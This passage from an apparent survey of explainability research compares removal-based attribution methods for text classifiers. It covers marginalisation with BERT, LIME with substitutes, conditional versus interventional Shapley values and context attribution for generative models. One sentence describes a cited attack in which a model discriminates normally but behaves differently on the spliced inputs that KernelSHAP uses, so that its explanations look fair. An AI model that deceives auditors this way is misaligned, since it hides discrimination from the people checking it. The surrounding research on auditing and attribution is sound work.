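Madsen, Reddy and Chandar reply that people should use the retrained model itself, so that the model being measured is also the one deployed. Hase and colleagues make the same case for counterfactual training, and contrast it with methods that train a separate model only to judge explanations. Because the loss of accuracy is small, this is a realistic choice for a developer who plans ahead and can train the model, but it does not help an outsider who has to explain a model already in use. Hase and colleagues concede that their training may not remove all of the random seed's influence on the scores.

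MCal changes less, because it leaves the weights alone and works only from the logits. Two altered texts with the same logits and the same removal rate get the same corrected output, so MCal cannot add a reliance on a word that the model ignores. Sridhar and colleagues intend the corrected classifier to replace the original, which would again make the explained and the deployed model the same. If a company deploys the original and uses MCal only for explanations, each score compares the deployed model's behaviour with outputs that it never gives.

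Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. In Harbecke and Alt's example, the classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative. For a carefully edited review, this tendency only interferes with measuring what "masterpiece" contributes, so correcting for it makes sense. But hotel guests also write reviews like "room good staff helpful", and there the tendency affects the deployed model's predictions. An explanation that corrected for it would hide why the model misclassified such a review.

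An auditor who cannot retrain the model can still score a text with two removal operators, such as the mask token and blocked attention, and compare the rankings. If a word ranks high with only one of them, the placeholder is a likely cause of the difference.

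## Does averaging over plausible replacement words give better explanations?

Marginalisation replaces a token with real words, which avoids both broken sentences and placeholders. It runs the classifier on the text with each of many plausible substitutes and averages the outputs, giving more weight to likelier substitutes. Two groups proposed this for text in 2020. Kim, Yi and colleagues called it input marginalisation in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, and Harbecke and Alt called theirs OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. Marginalisation did badly when Hase and colleagues compared removal operators by accuracy, but that comparison was unequal and did not test attribution scores.

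### A weighted average in place of a gap

To score a token, we hide it and let BERT estimate, from the rest of the text, the likelihood *q*(*w*) of every word *w* in its vocabulary. We then put each *w* into the gap and record *f*(*w*), the probability that the classifier gives to the class we want to explain. The average output is:

*M* = Σ *q*(*w*) × *f*(*w*)

The likelihoods add up to one, so *M* is the output we would expect if we knew the whole text except this token. Let *f*(*x*) be the output for the original text. Harbecke and Alt subtract probabilities, while Kim and colleagues subtract log-odds:

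probability score = *f*(*x*) − *M*

log-odds score = log₂[*f*(*x*) / (1 − *f*(*x*))] − log₂[*M* / (1 − *M*)]

A log-odds score of 1, or one bit, means that the odds with the word are twice the odds without it.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gives it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the odds fall from about 47 to 1 down to 8 to 1. The comma scores 2.5 bits, which is a lot for a punctuation mark. BERT's candidates for the same position include "a" and "not". If the comma itself takes all the remaining likelihood, the average works out as follows:

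| Token in the gap | Likelihood | Probability of "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the comma | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.9682 |
| "a" | 0.009 | 0.977 | 0.0088 |
| "not" | 0.002 | 0.457 | 0.0009 |
| Sum (*M*) | 1 | | 0.9779 |

The comma's score is now only 0.07 bits. "Not" would change the prediction, but it is too unlikely in this position to affect the average much.

Most words in BERT's vocabulary are very unlikely to fill any given gap, so Kim and colleagues skip those with a likelihood below 10⁻⁵ and divide the sum by the total likelihood of the rest. On average this left 791 of 30,522 words, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. Raising the cut-off to 10⁻³ left 33 words and a correlation of 0.993. At the 10⁻⁵ cut-off, a 20-token sentence still takes about 15,800 runs of the classifier, compared with 21 for deletion. Harbecke and Alt reduce the computation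 by sampling 100 substitutes for each position in proportion to their likelihood.

The method extends to several tokens. For two positions, we average over pairs of substitutes, and the likelihood of a pair (*v*, *w*) follows from the chain rule of probability:

*q*(*v*, *w*) = *q*(*v*) × *q*(*w* given *v*)

BERT computes *q*(*v*) with both positions hidden, then *q*(*w* given *v*) with *v* filled in. Two positions with 791 candidates each already give more than 600,000 pairs, so scoring long phrases this way is impractical without sampling.

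### A score relative to the alternatives

Marginalisation compares a word with its plausible replacements, which can reveal behaviour that deletion misses. In one of Harbecke and Alt's examples, a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. BERT's substitutes for "forced" included "warm", "sweet" and "wonderful". With any of these in place, the classifier gave "negative" a probability below 0.001, although the review still ended in "thoroughly condescending". The five other methods in the comparison, including deletion, gave "forced" little weight.

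Comparing a word with its alternatives can also produce scores that are easy to misread. In his thesis, Harbecke explains a classifier that gave "good film, but very glum" a 0.98 probability of being positive. "Glum" received a positive score, as if it were praise, because 26 of the 100 substitutes BERT supplied were "bad", which lowered the probability to 0.003. These 26 alone add 0.26 × (0.98 − 0.003), or about 0.25, to the score. The score is correct in the sense that "glum" lowered the probability less than the words that usually follow "but very". Kim and colleagues count such comparisons as a strength. In a negative review, their method gave "bit" a score against the negative class, because "a bit disappointing" is milder than "very disappointing".

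An average near the original output can hide large swings. Suppose a classifier gives a text a probability of 0.50, and half of the substitutes (by likelihood) raise it to 0.90 while the other half lower it to 0.10. The word scores 0, although the choice of word at that position matters a great deal. Harbecke and Alt therefore propose a second measure, the standard deviation of the outputs:

sensitivity = √( Σ *q*(*w*) × (*f*(*w*) − *M*)² )

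The value here is 0.40. It describes the position rather than the word, because the formula gives no special role to the word that appears there.

Harbecke and Alt also defend the probability score because it satisfies their zero-sum axiom, under which a word's scores for all the classes add up to zero. They prove that no method can satisfy this axiom and also make the scores of all the words add up to the model's predicted probability. Over all words and classes, the axiom requires the scores to total 0, while the other condition requires them to total 1. Shapley values avoid this conflict because, for each class, they add up to the difference between two predictions, and those differences total 0 over the classes. Kim and colleagues' log-odds score satisfies the axiom with two classes but generally not with three or more.

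To find out how much the choice of substitutes matters in practice, Harbecke and Alt scored the words of each sentence with several methods and calculated the correlation between the methods' scores. The tasks were MNLI, SST-2 and CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. Integrated gradients, in the last row, averages gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the real input.

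| Pair of methods | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation and deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Marginalisation and unknown token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Deletion and unknown token | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Marginalisation and integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Marginalisation gives clearly different explanations from deletion and replacement with the unknown token, which agree more with each other than with marginalisation. But we cannot infer from a low correlation which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt do not claim otherwise.

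The figures for CoLA are low because BERT was trained on mostly grammatical text, so its substitutes tend to repair a faulty sentence. For example, "John paid me against the book" becomes "John pushed me against the book", and the classifier's prediction changes. In Harbecke's follow-up analysis, words scored 0.275 on average in unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in acceptable ones. The method can find a word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, but it can rarely find one that keeps a sentence grammatical, because BERT seldom offers a substitute that would break the sentence. Marginalisation assumes that the language model's distribution over text matches the task's, which is not true for CoLA.

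### The winner changes with the test

Kim and colleagues supported their method with a version of the deletion curve for SST-2 film reviews. To avoid creating broken text, they replaced the highest-scored words, up to 20 percent of the text, with words sampled from BERT. Over 700 sentences, the area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.4972 for marginalisation, 0.5170 for the unknown token and 0.5284 for the padding token. They also used people's sentiment labels for individual words. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. Of the words labelled positive, 72 percent were in their sentence's top ten with marginalisation, compared with 64 percent with the padding token.

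Pham and colleagues suspected that the curve favoured marginalisation because both the method and the test used BERT to replace words. They repeated the experiment, added plain deletion as a method, and ran the test in two ways. These are the areas for SST-2:

| Source of the scores | Test deletes words | Test inserts BERT's substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.4241 | 0.5065 |
| Padding token | 0.4374 | 0.4970 |
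| Unknown token | 0.4464 | 0.5047 |
| Marginalisation | 0.4732 | 0.4922 |

Deletion ranked first when the test deleted words, marginalisation ranked first when the test inserted substitutes, and each ranked last on the other's test. The top-ranked method also changed on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked words, and again on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the substitutes.

Leave-one-out puts first the word whose deletion lowers the output most, so no other ranking can do better at the first step of a test that deletes words. A test that uses BERT's substitutes tends to favour marginalisation instead. When BERT can guess a word, its substitute is often the word itself and nothing changes, so a ranking does better if it puts unpredictable words first, as marginalisation tends to do. Pham and colleagues warn that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also remove words, have the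 same bias as the deletion test. For next-token models, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) likewise reports that the ranking of attribution methods depends on how the test replaces tokens.

Pham and colleagues then ran tests that they considered free of this bias. One was remove-and-retrain on SST-2, with five retrained classifiers for each setting. After 10 percent of the words were removed, accuracy was 74.6 percent with leave-one-out scores, 76.2 percent with marginalisation and 89.2 percent with random scores, where lower is better. This was the only significant difference between leave-one-out and marginalisation (*p* = 0.037) in six comparisons, across three removal rates and both deletion and BERT's substitutes. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of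 at least one *p*-value that low. The result supports their conclusion that marginalisation is no better than leave-one-out, but it is weak evidence that marginalisation is worse.

Leave-one-out also agreed more than marginalisation with the words that people had marked. Its token F1 on SST was 0.534, compared with 0.519 for marginalisation. On MultiRC, where the texts average about 299 tokens, the scores were 0.232 and 0.093. The large gap on MultiRC is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had marked whole sentences there, so a method lost points for every predictable "the" or "of" it left out. The scores on both datasets measure only the plausibility of the explanations.

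Pham and colleagues explain these results partly by arguing that the problem marginalisation is meant to solve hardly exists when only one word is missing. Deleting a single word lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC, while replacing it with BERT's substitute lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points respectively. Broken grammar therefore rarely changes a classifier's decision, but it can still distort a score. In the comma example, the padding token did not lower accuracy because the review was still classified as positive, but it gave the comma a score of 2.5 bits.

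Pham and colleagues' own evidence also has a gap. To save time, they averaged over only BERT's ten most likely words. The areas under the curve hardly changed, but the scores correlated with those from the full method at only 0.72 on average, so some individual explanations must have differed considerably.

### Why predictable words score near zero

The most serious objection to marginalisation came from a check that randomises the classification layer. On SST-2, Pham and colleagues found that 71 percent of leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62 percent of marginalisation scores. The average change in size was 0.46 for leave-one-out and 0.31 for marginalisation. The scores for some words, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", stayed near zero through three rounds of randomisation.

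The formula explains why. BERT's list of substitutes includes the original word, and putting that word back changes nothing. Let *q*₀ be the likelihood of the original word, and let *A* be the average output over all the other words, with their likelihoods rescaled to add up to one. Then:

*M* = *q*₀ × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *q*₀) × *A*

probability score = *f*(*x*) − *M* = (1 − *q*₀) × (*f*(*x*) − *A*)

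The difference *f*(*x*) − *A* measures how much the classifier's output depends on having this word rather than another. But the formula multiplies it by 1 − *q*₀, which depends only on BERT. The difference cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 − *q*₀ for any classifier. BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979 in "a good stepping stone", so its score can be at most 0.021. For "hot", with a likelihood of 0.9997, the limit is 0.0003.

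Including the original word in the average can reverse the ranking of two words. Suppose replacing one word with a different one would lower the classifier's output by 0.80 on average, and BERT gives the original word a likelihood of 0.90. Its score is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. Replacing another word would lower the output by only 0.20 on average, but BERT gives that word a likelihood of 0.10, so its score is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The word that matters less to the classifier ranks higher.

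Predictable words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word 49 percent of the time on SST, 59 percent on e-SNLI and 65 percent on MultiRC. When it guessed correctly, it gave the word an average likelihood of between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues derive from this a typical upper limit of 0.19 for the scores of such words.

That limit applies to differences in probability, but Pham and colleagues' scores are differences in log-odds. If a classifier gives the full text a probability of 0.999, *q*₀ is 0.90 and *A* is 0.50, the probability score is only 0.05, but the log-odds score is 5.7 bits. When a classifier is very confident, even a small chance of a different word changes the odds a lot. With *q*₀ at 0.9997, as for "hot", the log-odds score would drop to 0.2 bits. So the flaw affects both kinds of score when BERT is almost certain of a word, but it affects log-odds scores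 much less than probability scores when BERT is only fairly sure.

The scores depend on BERT as well as on the classifier, as an experiment by Kim and colleagues shows. They trained BERT further on film reviews, left the classifier unchanged and recomputed the scores. The score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another from 0.631 to 0.321. They considered the new scores more reasonable because neither word expresses sentiment. But the classifier had not changed, so we learn nothing new about it from the drop. Neutral words may score low on average for a similar reason. BERT can easily guess commas and words like "the", so they would score low even if a classifier relied on them.

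Harbecke defends low scores for predictable words. In his view, the method measures what information a word adds to the rest of the text, and a word that BERT can guess adds almost none. This is consistent, but Pham and colleagues want to know something different, namely which words the classifier used. A classifier may use "hot" directly even though it could have inferred the word from "air balloons". The same disagreement arises over conditional Shapley values, which also fill in missing words from the remaining ones.

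Even on Harbecke's reading, scores for single words can mislead. In Pham and colleagues' example, people are preparing hot air balloons for takeoff in one sentence and cars for racing in the other, and the classifier correctly predicts a contradiction. "Hot", "air" and "balloons" are each easy to predict from the other two, with likelihoods of 0.9997, 0.988 and 0.963, so all three score near zero, even though together they are much of the reason for the contradiction. "Great" and "wonderful" had the same problem, and BERT makes it worse because it is good at predicting the words in set phrases. Pham and colleagues suggest that marginalisation may work better on whole phrases, which are harder to predict.

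One could instead leave the original word out of the average, which gives *f*(*x*) − *A* directly. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining words would all be implausible, so the altered text would again be out-of-distribution. This objection is convincing for "hot", where all the other words together have a likelihood of 0.0003. It is weaker for a word with a likelihood of 0.82, because the alternatives then share 0.18 and may include ordinary words.

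### Filling the gaps in LIME's copies

Plausible substitutes should help more when many words are missing. Deleting words the way LIME does lowered accuracy by 16.4 points on SST, 25.7 on e-SNLI and 17.9 on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues therefore made a version of LIME in which BERT fills each gap with the most likely word. Like marginalisation, this version uses plausible substitutes, but it doesn't take a weighted average over many of them because that would have been too slow.

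They compared the two versions by remove-and-retrain, using 1,000 copies of each text. The table gives the retrained classifiers' accuracy on SST-2 after the top-scored words were deleted, with leave-one-out for comparison. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation.

| Words removed | LIME | LIME with BERT's substitutes | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| 20 percent | 75.3 | 72.2 | 68.9 |
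| 30 percent | 77.5 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

BERT's substitutes, which made the text more natural, improved LIME at every rate. LIME also improved when the test replaced words instead of deleting them, although the difference at 30 percent was then only 0.1 points. In the deletion test, however, simple leave-one-out did better than the improved LIME at 20 and 30 percent.

Using BERT's substitutes did not make LIME's explanations agree more closely with people. Token F1 on SST was 0.568 for ordinary LIME and 0.557 with the substitutes, and training BERT further on film reviews made no difference. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Predictable words may also have lowered the new version's score. When BERT restores a word that LIME removed, LIME still records the word as absent, which pulls its coefficient towards zero.

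The benefit was even smaller for Anchors, which looks for a small set of words sufficient to keep a prediction. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) reports that Anchors ran ten times slower with BERT's substitutes than with a fixed placeholder, even on short texts, and its explanations were not significantly better.

### Choosing substitutes for a purpose

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) later averaged over substitutes too, in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. They first tried BERT, but one or a few very common words took nearly all the likelihood, so they switched to a version of GPT-2 that fills a gap with one to seven tokens. They wanted to explain why classifiers label a text as hate speech, so they trained the filling model only on harmless text. Otherwise it might fill the gaps with new abuse, and the label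 would stay the same for a reason unrelated to the word under study.

One method gives each word two scores. Necessity is roughly how often the label changes when the word is replaced, alone or with others. Sufficiency is how often the label stays the same when other words are replaced and this one remains. In explicitly hateful sentences, one classifier had an average sufficiency of 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women". The classifier labelled 78 percent of neutral or friendly statements about Muslims as hateful, compared with 2 percent of those about women.

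This is better evidence than overlap with human highlights, because the scores predicted mistakes on other texts. They also differed between two classifiers that had nearly the same scores under SHAP, an ordinary Shapley method. The classifiers' average SHAP scores for "Muslims" were 0.39 and 0.37, while their sufficiency scores were 0.82 and 0.41. The first classifier wrongly flagged 78 percent of the harmless statements about Muslims, and the second flagged 22 percent. But the benefit may come mostly from having two scores, since Balkır and colleagues found the same overall trends when they used plain mask tokens instead of generated text.

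Chen, Jiang and Tu (2024), in *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement*, used marginalisation to train classifiers rather than to explain them. During training, they rewarded a classifier for giving higher scores to words that people had marked as important than to other words. With one training example per class, this raised accuracy at recognising what users wanted from a voice assistant from 65.7 to 70.6 percent when BERT supplied the substitutes, and to 73.3 percent when they were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT's fluent substitutes often kept the meaning of the sentence, so replacing an important word removed little information. Random words make worse sentences but reliably remove the original meaning. In other settings, such as classifying sentence pairs with 500 training examples, both kinds of substitute did about equally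 well.

The newest version, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), has Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose replacement words according to instructions rather than likelihood. Claude writes 20 altered copies of each text for LIME, half meant to keep the classifier's label and half meant to change it. For the second half, the instructions forbid synonyms for important words, so that "terrible" becomes "great" and not "poor". This counters a language model's tendency to put back the meaning that LIME is trying to remove.

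Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts by measuring how often it ranked a human-marked word above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.681 on SST-2, compared with 0.665 for integrated gradients and about 0.51 for ordinary LIME. On CoLA it scored 0.598, compared with 0.540 for integrated gradients and about 0.25 for LIME. LIME's result on CoLA is far worse than random order, so beating it there is only weak evidence for the method.

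These comparisons measure plausibility, which favours the method. It prioritises replacing words that seem important in advance, such as strong sentiment words, and prompts a language model for substitutes that would change the label. The words a language model treats as important are likely to be similar to those a person would choose, so the scores could match the human marks well even where the classifier relied on something else.

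## Should a missing word be inferred from the words around it?

Harbecke disagrees with Pham and colleagues about whether a word that BERT can infer from its neighbours, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", should score near zero. Researchers explaining models of tabular data were already debating a similar question in 2019, mostly in work on Shapley values.

Conditional removal fills in the missing inputs using what the remaining ones suggest. Interventional removal fills them in without regard to the remaining ones. If *x* is the input being explained, the two definitions of *u*(*S*), the output when only the inputs in *S* remain, are:

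conditional *u*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ]

interventional *u*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) ]

Here *X* is an input drawn at random from the data, *r* stands for the removed inputs, and E is the average over the draws. The first formula, which is conditional, uses only draws that agree with *x* on the inputs in *S*. The second, which is interventional, uses every draw and replaces the removed inputs with its values. Marginalisation with BERT removes one word at a time and uses the conditional formula. A fixed placeholder does not depend on the remaining words, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats it as a limiting case of interventional removal.

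### Two inputs that always agree

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how much this choice matters. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs the first and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half of the time. We want to explain the output when both are 1.

| Inputs kept | Conditional output | Interventional output |
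|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The definitions differ only when the second input is the only one kept. Conditional removal fills in the first input based on the second, so the first must also be 1 and the output is 1. Interventional removal draws the first input from the data regardless of the second, so the output averages 0.5.

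With conditional removal, whichever input we add first raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each Shapley value is therefore (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, so the unused input gets half the credit. With interventional removal, the input the model uses adds 0.5 in either order and the unused input adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0. Conditional leave-one-out gives both inputs 0, because each can be inferred from the other.

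The interventional values describe this model best, but they rely on inputs that pair a 1 with a 0, which never occur in the data. This is not a problem here because we know the model's formula, but a trained network might respond to such inputs in any way.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose half the captions in a collection read "people prepare hot air balloons" and half read "people prepare fast racing cars". A classifier outputs 1 if it finds "hot" and 0 otherwise. If we treat "air balloons" as a single input, conditional Shapley values give 0.25 to "hot" and 0.25 to "air balloons", even though the classifier ignores "air balloons". Interventional Shapley values give 0.5 to "hot" and 0 to "air balloons", but computing them means running the classifier on "fast air balloons" and "hot racing cars". Marginalisation gives both "hot" and "air balloons" a score of 0.

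A second classifier that checked only for "air balloons" would give the same output as the first on every caption in the collection. Conditional removal could not distinguish them, because it runs a model only on captions from the collection. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that this holds for any two models that agree on the data, and they count it as an advantage. It is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know which words a classifier uses. The only way to find out without looking inside the network is to test the classifier on a caption from outside the collection, such as "fast air balloons".

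### The causal argument for ignoring the other inputs

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real features of an object from the values that a program receives. The real features may depend on each other, but the program accepts any combination of values, and those values alone determine its output. To measure the effect of one input, we should set it to the value of interest and leave the others unaffected by drawing them from their usual distribution. This is an intervention in Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and it leads to the second formula above. It requires no knowledge of real-world causal links, whereas *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a method that uses them.

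Pham and colleagues also use Pearl's notation, but they apply it to marginalisation, which they call the closest estimate of the effect of "realistically" removing a word. Marginalisation isn't an intervention on the model's inputs in Janzing and colleagues' sense, because the substitute depends on the remaining words.

Lundberg and Lee defined their Shapley method, SHAP, with conditional removal. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they assumed that the inputs were independent and used interventional averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional averages are the right quantity, and that changing the software to match the original definition more closely makes it worse.

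They also tested both kinds of value on linear models, taking an input's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. Interventional values had smaller errors. However, for a linear model, the interventional Shapley value equals exactly that product, so the test could hardly have favoured conditional values and is much weaker evidence than the causal argument.

### The argument for realistic inputs

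Frye and colleagues object that interventional removal tests a model on inputs it was never trained to handle. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 numbers. In 99 percent of the rows, all 20 numbers were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining rows, the outliers, the first five numbers were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation had to give the five highest scores to those five numbers. Interventional Shapley values failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often.

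Splicing causes these errors because mixing numbers from a row of zeros with numbers from a row of ones gives a row that looks like an outlier, even when neither original row was an outlier. One limit of the experiment is that Frye and colleagues designed the data, so they knew the exact conditional distribution, which nobody knows for real data. Another is that they judged the explanations by how the outliers were made, without checking how the model recognised them.

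Another of their experiments shows why the dispute is hard to settle. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of people. The interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar.

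Both results are correct. Changing the recorded sex no longer affected the predictions, but the network could still get much the same information from other inputs. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination needs the conditional value. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) worry about the opposite mistake, in which conditional credit leads an auditor to believe that a model uses a feature its designers left out.

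Interventional removal is also open to deception. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which a model discriminates on ordinary inputs but behaves differently on the spliced inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations make the model look fair.

### Explaining the model or the data

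*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. A person refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. But a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about any particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data.

For the first case, they trained a linear model to predict loan defaults. They replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when features were ranked by their interventional values. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is the change in the prediction caused by moving that feature to its average.

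In the second, more informative case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes the model had ignored. But interventional values also found more of the 40 when the researchers trained a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while the calculations needed for conditional values took six hours.

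Researchers still disagree about which should be the default. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours conditional values, arguing that the alternatives give too much weight to a model's formula and too little to the statistical structure. Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent factors, for which the two kinds of value are equal.

### Several quantities under one name

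The proof that only one formula satisfies Shapley's conditions takes *u*(*S*) as given, so it doesn't determine how *u*(*S*) should be defined. Sundararajan and Najmi list several definitions in use, including conditional averages, a fixed baseline and a baseline drawn at random. The resulting scores are all called Shapley values but can differ greatly. The null player condition requires a score of zero for an input that never changes *u*(*S*), but not for every input that never changes the model's output *f*. In the two-input example, the second input never changes *f* but does change the conditional *u*(*S*), so its score of 0.25 breaks none of Shapley's conditions. In a linear model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained to predict the progress of diabetes, seven of the ten inputs had no effect on the output, yet all seven received nonzero scores under the conditional definition.

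They also found that conditional values can depend heavily on how sparse the data are. The simplest estimate of a conditional average uses only the rows that match the known inputs. If no two rows share a value for any input, knowing one value leaves only one row, so the first input added always gets all the credit. Every input then gets the same score when averaged over all orders, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this.

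Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two definitions a "catch-22", since conditional scores require a model of how the inputs are related and interventional scores require unrealistic inputs. They also show that adding a copy of an input changes the conditional scores of the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. If we count "hot", "air" and "balloons" as three inputs in the caption example, each gets a conditional score of 0.167. The conditional score for "hot" therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.167, while its interventional score stays at 0.5.

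Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report which definition they used. This matters especially for SHAP, because a reader who knows only the definition in Lundberg and Lee's paper would misinterpret KernelSHAP's scores.

### What carries over to text

In text, almost every word is partly predictable from the others, so the two definitions nearly always disagree. Janzing and colleagues' causal argument still applies, because a language model can process any sequence of tokens. Their way of filling the gaps is harder to apply to text. For leave-one-out, it puts one out-of-place word into an otherwise intact sentence, which is often tolerable. For Shapley values, it fills half of a review with words from another review, so Frye and colleagues' objection applies fully.

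The data are also too sparse to compute the conditional averages from matching texts, because a few words are usually enough to identify a long review uniquely. For tables, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explores using large pretrained models to estimate these averages. Text has had such models for years, and BERT can suggest substitutes for phrases that appear nowhere in the dataset.

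Kumar and colleagues' point about copies applies to tokenizers. If a tokenizer splits a word into more pieces, conditional Shapley values divide the credit differently even when the classifier behaves the same. Whole phrases are a rough equivalent of Chen and colleagues' independent factors. If we remove "hot air balloons" as one unit, it scores 0.5 under both definitions. The score no longer shows which word the classifier relies on, but we can test that separately with "fast air balloons".

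Training a model on altered inputs, one remedy for out-of-distribution text, also affects this choice. Frye and colleagues estimate conditional averages by training a second model to reproduce the first model's outputs from partly masked inputs. Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training does something similar within the classifier itself, using labels instead of outputs. After such training, the classifier would output 1 for "air balloons" with "hot" masked, so leave-one-out would give "hot" a score of 0. The training makes the masked caption familiar, but it also moves the scores towards conditional scores. "Air balloons" would then deserve some credit, because the retrained classifier does use those words when "hot" is missing.

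Work on current language models has seldom directly addressed whether to infer a missing word. *llmSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley values by running a model on subsets of the prompt, leaving out the missing parts instead of inferring them. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

The clearest conditional method for next-token models comes from Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. It needs no BERT, because the model being explained supplies the substitutes. A next-token model sees only the text before a gap, so they use Bayes' rule to take account of the text after it. The likelihood *q*(*w*) of a substitute *w* is proportional to:

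P(*w* | earlier tokens) × P(later tokens | earlier tokens and *w*)

Suppose a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.01 after "people prepare" and "fast" a probability of 0.02. If "air balloons" then follows "hot" with a probability of 0.1 and "fast" with a probability of 0.000001, the products are 0.001 and 0.00000002. With no other candidates, *q*("hot") is 0.99998. The score of a token is then:

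score = log[ P(response | prompt) / Σ *q*(*w*) × P(response | prompt with *w*) ]

As in marginalisation with BERT, the sum includes the original token, which limits the score to at most −log *q*₀, where *q*₀ is that token's likelihood. For "hot", the limit is about 0.00002 (natural logarithm). The method also requires trying every token in the vocabulary at each position.

Shilpika and colleagues make these scores easier to interpret by also calculating the entropy of *q*, which is low when the context nearly determines the token. In tests of eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts, most near-zero scores came with low entropy. Such a score shows only that the context implied the word, and finding out whether the model used it requires a less likely substitute. In the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, more of the near-zero scores came with high entropy. This is evidence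 that the particular word hardly mattered, because it was hard to guess but made little difference to the response.

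## How are removal methods applied to large generative models?

A removal method can measure changes in the probability a classifier gives to one class, but a generative model returns text, so researchers must choose how to turn that text into a number. The inputs are also longer than a film review, because people ask these models questions about whole documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "context attribution" for tracing a response back to the parts of the supplied text that caused it.

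Removal methods measure whether a sentence caused a model's response, which is different from whether the sentence supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it. A sentence may also support a response without having affected it, for example when it states a fact the model had already learned in training.

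### Turning a response into a number

If the model reveals its probabilities, we can keep the original response fixed and measure how likely the model finds it after each removal. For a response of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₗ:

log P(response | prompt) = Σ log P(*r*ₜ | prompt, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.684. Deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the second probability to 0.10 and leaves the others unchanged, so the product falls to 0.0855. The sentence's score is the fall in log-probability, which is ln 8, or about 2.08. Each removal takes one pass through the network because the model scores the existing response instead of generating a new one. To explain a single statement in the response, we add up the changes in log-probability for that statement's tokens only and leave the earlier part of the response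 in place.

When we can't see the model's probabilities, we must have it write a new response to each altered prompt and measure how similar that response is to the original one. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the words in the two responses, giving rare words more weight. This is a crude measure of whether the meaning changed, since "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share most of their words. Responses can also mean the same thing in different words, and *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* gives an example of two such medical recommendations.

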